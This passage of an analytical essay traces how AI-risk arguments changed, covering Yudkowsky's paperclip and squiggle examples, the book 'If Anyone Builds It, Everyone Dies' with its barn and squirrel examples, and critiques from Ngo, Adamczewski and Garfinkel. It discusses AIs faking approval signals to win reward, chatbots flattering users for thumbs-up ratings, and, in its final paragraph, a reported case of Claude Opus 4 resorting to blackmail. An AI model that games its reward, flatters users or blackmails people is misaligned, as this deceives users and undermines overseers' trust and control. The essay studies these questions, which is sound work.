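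Some readers objected to the new name. One argued that an AI that makes literal paperclips and an AI that makes squiggles are different ideas, despite their common origin. Another agreed and said they had seen no argument that squiggles were more likely.

The paperclip maximizer never depended on reward-seeking. If engineers trained an AI by rewarding it for each paperclip, and it came to want paperclips, it would keep making them after the reward stopped, so it would not be a reward optimizer by Turner's definition.

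Yudkowsky's retelling is not a concession, because the early messages about paperclips don't claim that a trained AI will want what it was trained on. His arguments about atoms and stable goals hold however the AI got its goal, and applying the example to trained systems refines the argument. His account of the original lesson is harder to accept, because it rests on his memory and the 2004 exchange is evidence against it. He has acknowledged a fault only in the wording, saying in effect that he should have talked about squiggles from the start.

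### "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) for a general audience. They describe modern AIs as "grown" rather than "crafted", because training finds structures that work but developers don't know what those structures are. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, whose author is more optimistic than they are, also describes their core argument as being about AIs built with "anything like current techniques". So the argument concerns the kind of system that Turner wrote about.

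The book's online supplement explains why such an AI won't want what people trained it for. Its example is an AI trained to paint a barn red. The AI might come to like moving its arm smoothly, seeing bright colors or getting approving looks, and would most likely have a mixture of many such preferences. All of them lead to a red barn in training, but they could lead to very different behavior if the AI were much smarter or had more control over its surroundings.

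The approving looks are the closest this example comes to reward-seeking, but Yudkowsky and Soares give them no special weight. An AI that wanted them might fake them, as Hibbard's AI was expected to fake smiles.

Yudkowsky and Soares again use human evolution as evidence that training fails in this way, and they add a poll. They asked people online whether they would pay a "shady superbeing" one dollar to have a million children each born with one of the payer's chromosomes. Of more than 1,500 people who answered, 48.9 percent refused. When the price was $10,000, only 30 percent accepted. Yudkowsky and Soares divide a million by the 46 chromosomes in a human cell and compare the offer to having 21,739 children. The correct figure is about 43,478, because a child gets only 23 chromosomes from each parent. They warn against taking the poll too seriously, since it was partly a joke and Yudkowsky's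 followers are not typical. A small majority accepted the one-dollar offer, so the poll shows that people have some interest in spreading their genes, though a limited one.

Another page, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, describes how training might produce such preferences. In its example, a squirrel's instinct to hide nuts was much easier to evolve than the ability to work out that storing them would help it survive the winter and reproduce. That reasoning takes a brain that understands winter, food and mating, and the squirrel's ancestors had to survive many winters before any such brain could evolve. Yudkowsky and Soares think gradient descent likewise tends to produce whatever mechanism most easily improves behavior right away. They guess that today's AIs have many shallow drives, and consider it "fairly likely" that a superintelligence would inherit a messy set of goals from them.

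This resembles the mesa-optimization paper's argument that proxies take less computation to pursue than the base objective. It also gives some support to the strong claim, because a plan to get reward requires a concept of reward, whereas a habit of flattering people does not. The support is weaker for language models, which already have that concept when reinforcement learning begins.

Yudkowsky and Soares then suppose that training could produce only AIs with coherent long-term goals. The training data would still be ambiguous, because "do what's genuinely helpful" and "do what makes the human say you're being helpful" would fit it equally well. They write that modern AIs are in practice learning to "do whatever makes the humans press thumbs-up", and that this is "just as theory has predicted for decades".

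A thumbs-up can itself be the training signal, so this sentence describes something very close to reward-seeking. That fits poorly with the squirrel example, because the squirrel doesn't want what evolution selected for, while an AI that wants a thumbs-up wants almost exactly what its training rewarded. Yudkowsky and Soares can treat both as failures because they compare the squirrel's drive with the signal that shaped it, and the thumbs-up with what people hoped it would measure.

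They also use chatbots' flattery as evidence for both. Just before the passage about the thumbs-up, they attribute the flattery to something like an instinct. A chatbot with such an instinct would keep flattering a user who gave every compliment a thumbs-down, while one that wanted a thumbs-up would stop. We can't tell which kind chatbots are from seeing them flatter people who like it.

The words "for decades" present the view as old, and Yudkowsky's 2003 warning to Hibbard partly supports this. But he expected the flaw to stay hidden until the AI was powerful enough to replace people, and chatbots that flatter their users are not that powerful. Muehlhauser and Helm also took a different view in 2012. Writing for the institute that became MIRI, they described existing reinforcement learners as agents whose only goal was reward. Yudkowsky and Soares don't mention that view on either page,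 or discuss whether their own had changed.

The test gives a mild result here too. Yudkowsky and Soares could not withdraw Muehlhauser and Helm's claim, because they had not made it. Yudkowsky's own confident prediction in 2003 was about a machine with a built-in standard, whereas the squirrel example is about drives that nobody installed. The supplement refines that prediction by extending it to a different kind of system. A participant in a LessWrong discussion was more open about the difference. They said that the older arguments were about problems that careful design could solve, and that deep learning added a second layer of problems, because an AI that people grow will almost unavoidably have inner alignment problems.

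### Writers who had already noticed a shift

Others had begun to ask years earlier whether the case for AI risk was changing. In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019), Ngo considered several explanations. One was that only the emphasis had changed, because readers had misinterpreted the original arguments or proponents had stressed some of their beliefs over others. Yudkowsky gives the same explanation for the paperclips. Ngo thought the other explanations would be weak evidence against the importance of AI safety. He doubted that any single explanation accounted for most of the change, and thought none reflected badly on anyone.

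A few months later, Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, compared newer arguments with those in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He found three main features in the book's argument: the alignment problem is the source of the risk, AI's abilities will jump suddenly, and an existential catastrophe is likely. Paul Christiano and Katja Grace, another researcher on AI risk, had dropped the sudden jump but still argued that misaligned AI could take the future out of human control. Other writers had turned to misuse of AI or to war between great powers.

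Adamczewski considered the sudden jump crucial to Bostrom's argument, so by the test, Bostrom would have conceded a point if he had given it up. Christiano and Grace, however, were offering their own arguments. Adamczewski didn't accuse anyone of hiding a change, but he thought people who prioritize AI should clarify which arguments actually motivate them, which suggests that many had not. None of the changes he lists concerns what people expected reinforcement learning to produce.

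Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, was more critical. In *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, an interview published by Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), he said he had at first found the classic arguments quite convincing but now had many doubts. He was more sympathetic to some newer arguments, but said that many of them amounted to "a couple of blog posts written in the past year". He wouldn't have felt comfortable urging people to change careers, or donors to give millions, on that basis alone. He thought the classic arguments were weak despite their detail and the newer ones needed more development, but he didn't accuse their proponents of concealing a change.

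One of Garfinkel's objections shows why the original meaning of the paperclips matters. Classic examples suggest that human preferences are too subtle to state precisely. Garfinkel answered that machine learning already produces systems that recognize faces and fly helicopters, although nobody can state precisely how to do either. This is a good reply if the danger is that people will write down the wrong goal. It is much weaker against Yudkowsky's later account, in which an AI may understand what people want and still have acquired some other goal. Bostrom had partly anticipated the reply in 2003, when he suggested that people could ask a superintelligence to work out what they really meant by a request, but his suggestion still depended on the AI wanting to help.

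Another of Garfinkel's objections applies to the barn example. He pointed out that most possible ways to build an airplane leave at least one window open. If a plane has 100 windows, each open or closed, only one of the 2¹⁰⁰ combinations (about 10³⁰) has every window closed, yet engineers reliably build that one. We can't predict a technology by counting possible designs, because the process that creates it may strongly favor the good ones. Similarly, many motives could lead an AI to paint a barn, but that doesn't mean training will produce a bad one.

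Yudkowsky and Soares partly answer this with their squirrels, by describing a process and explaining why it would favor crude drives. How well the answer works depends on whether AI training is more like evolution or more like an aircraft factory, where people inspect the windows before takeoff. Yudkowsky and Soares think developers can't yet inspect AIs this way. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, they accept that today's AIs are helpful to most users most of the time, but argue that an AI with strange drives would be too. They look for the difference in unusual cases, such as one in which Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail.
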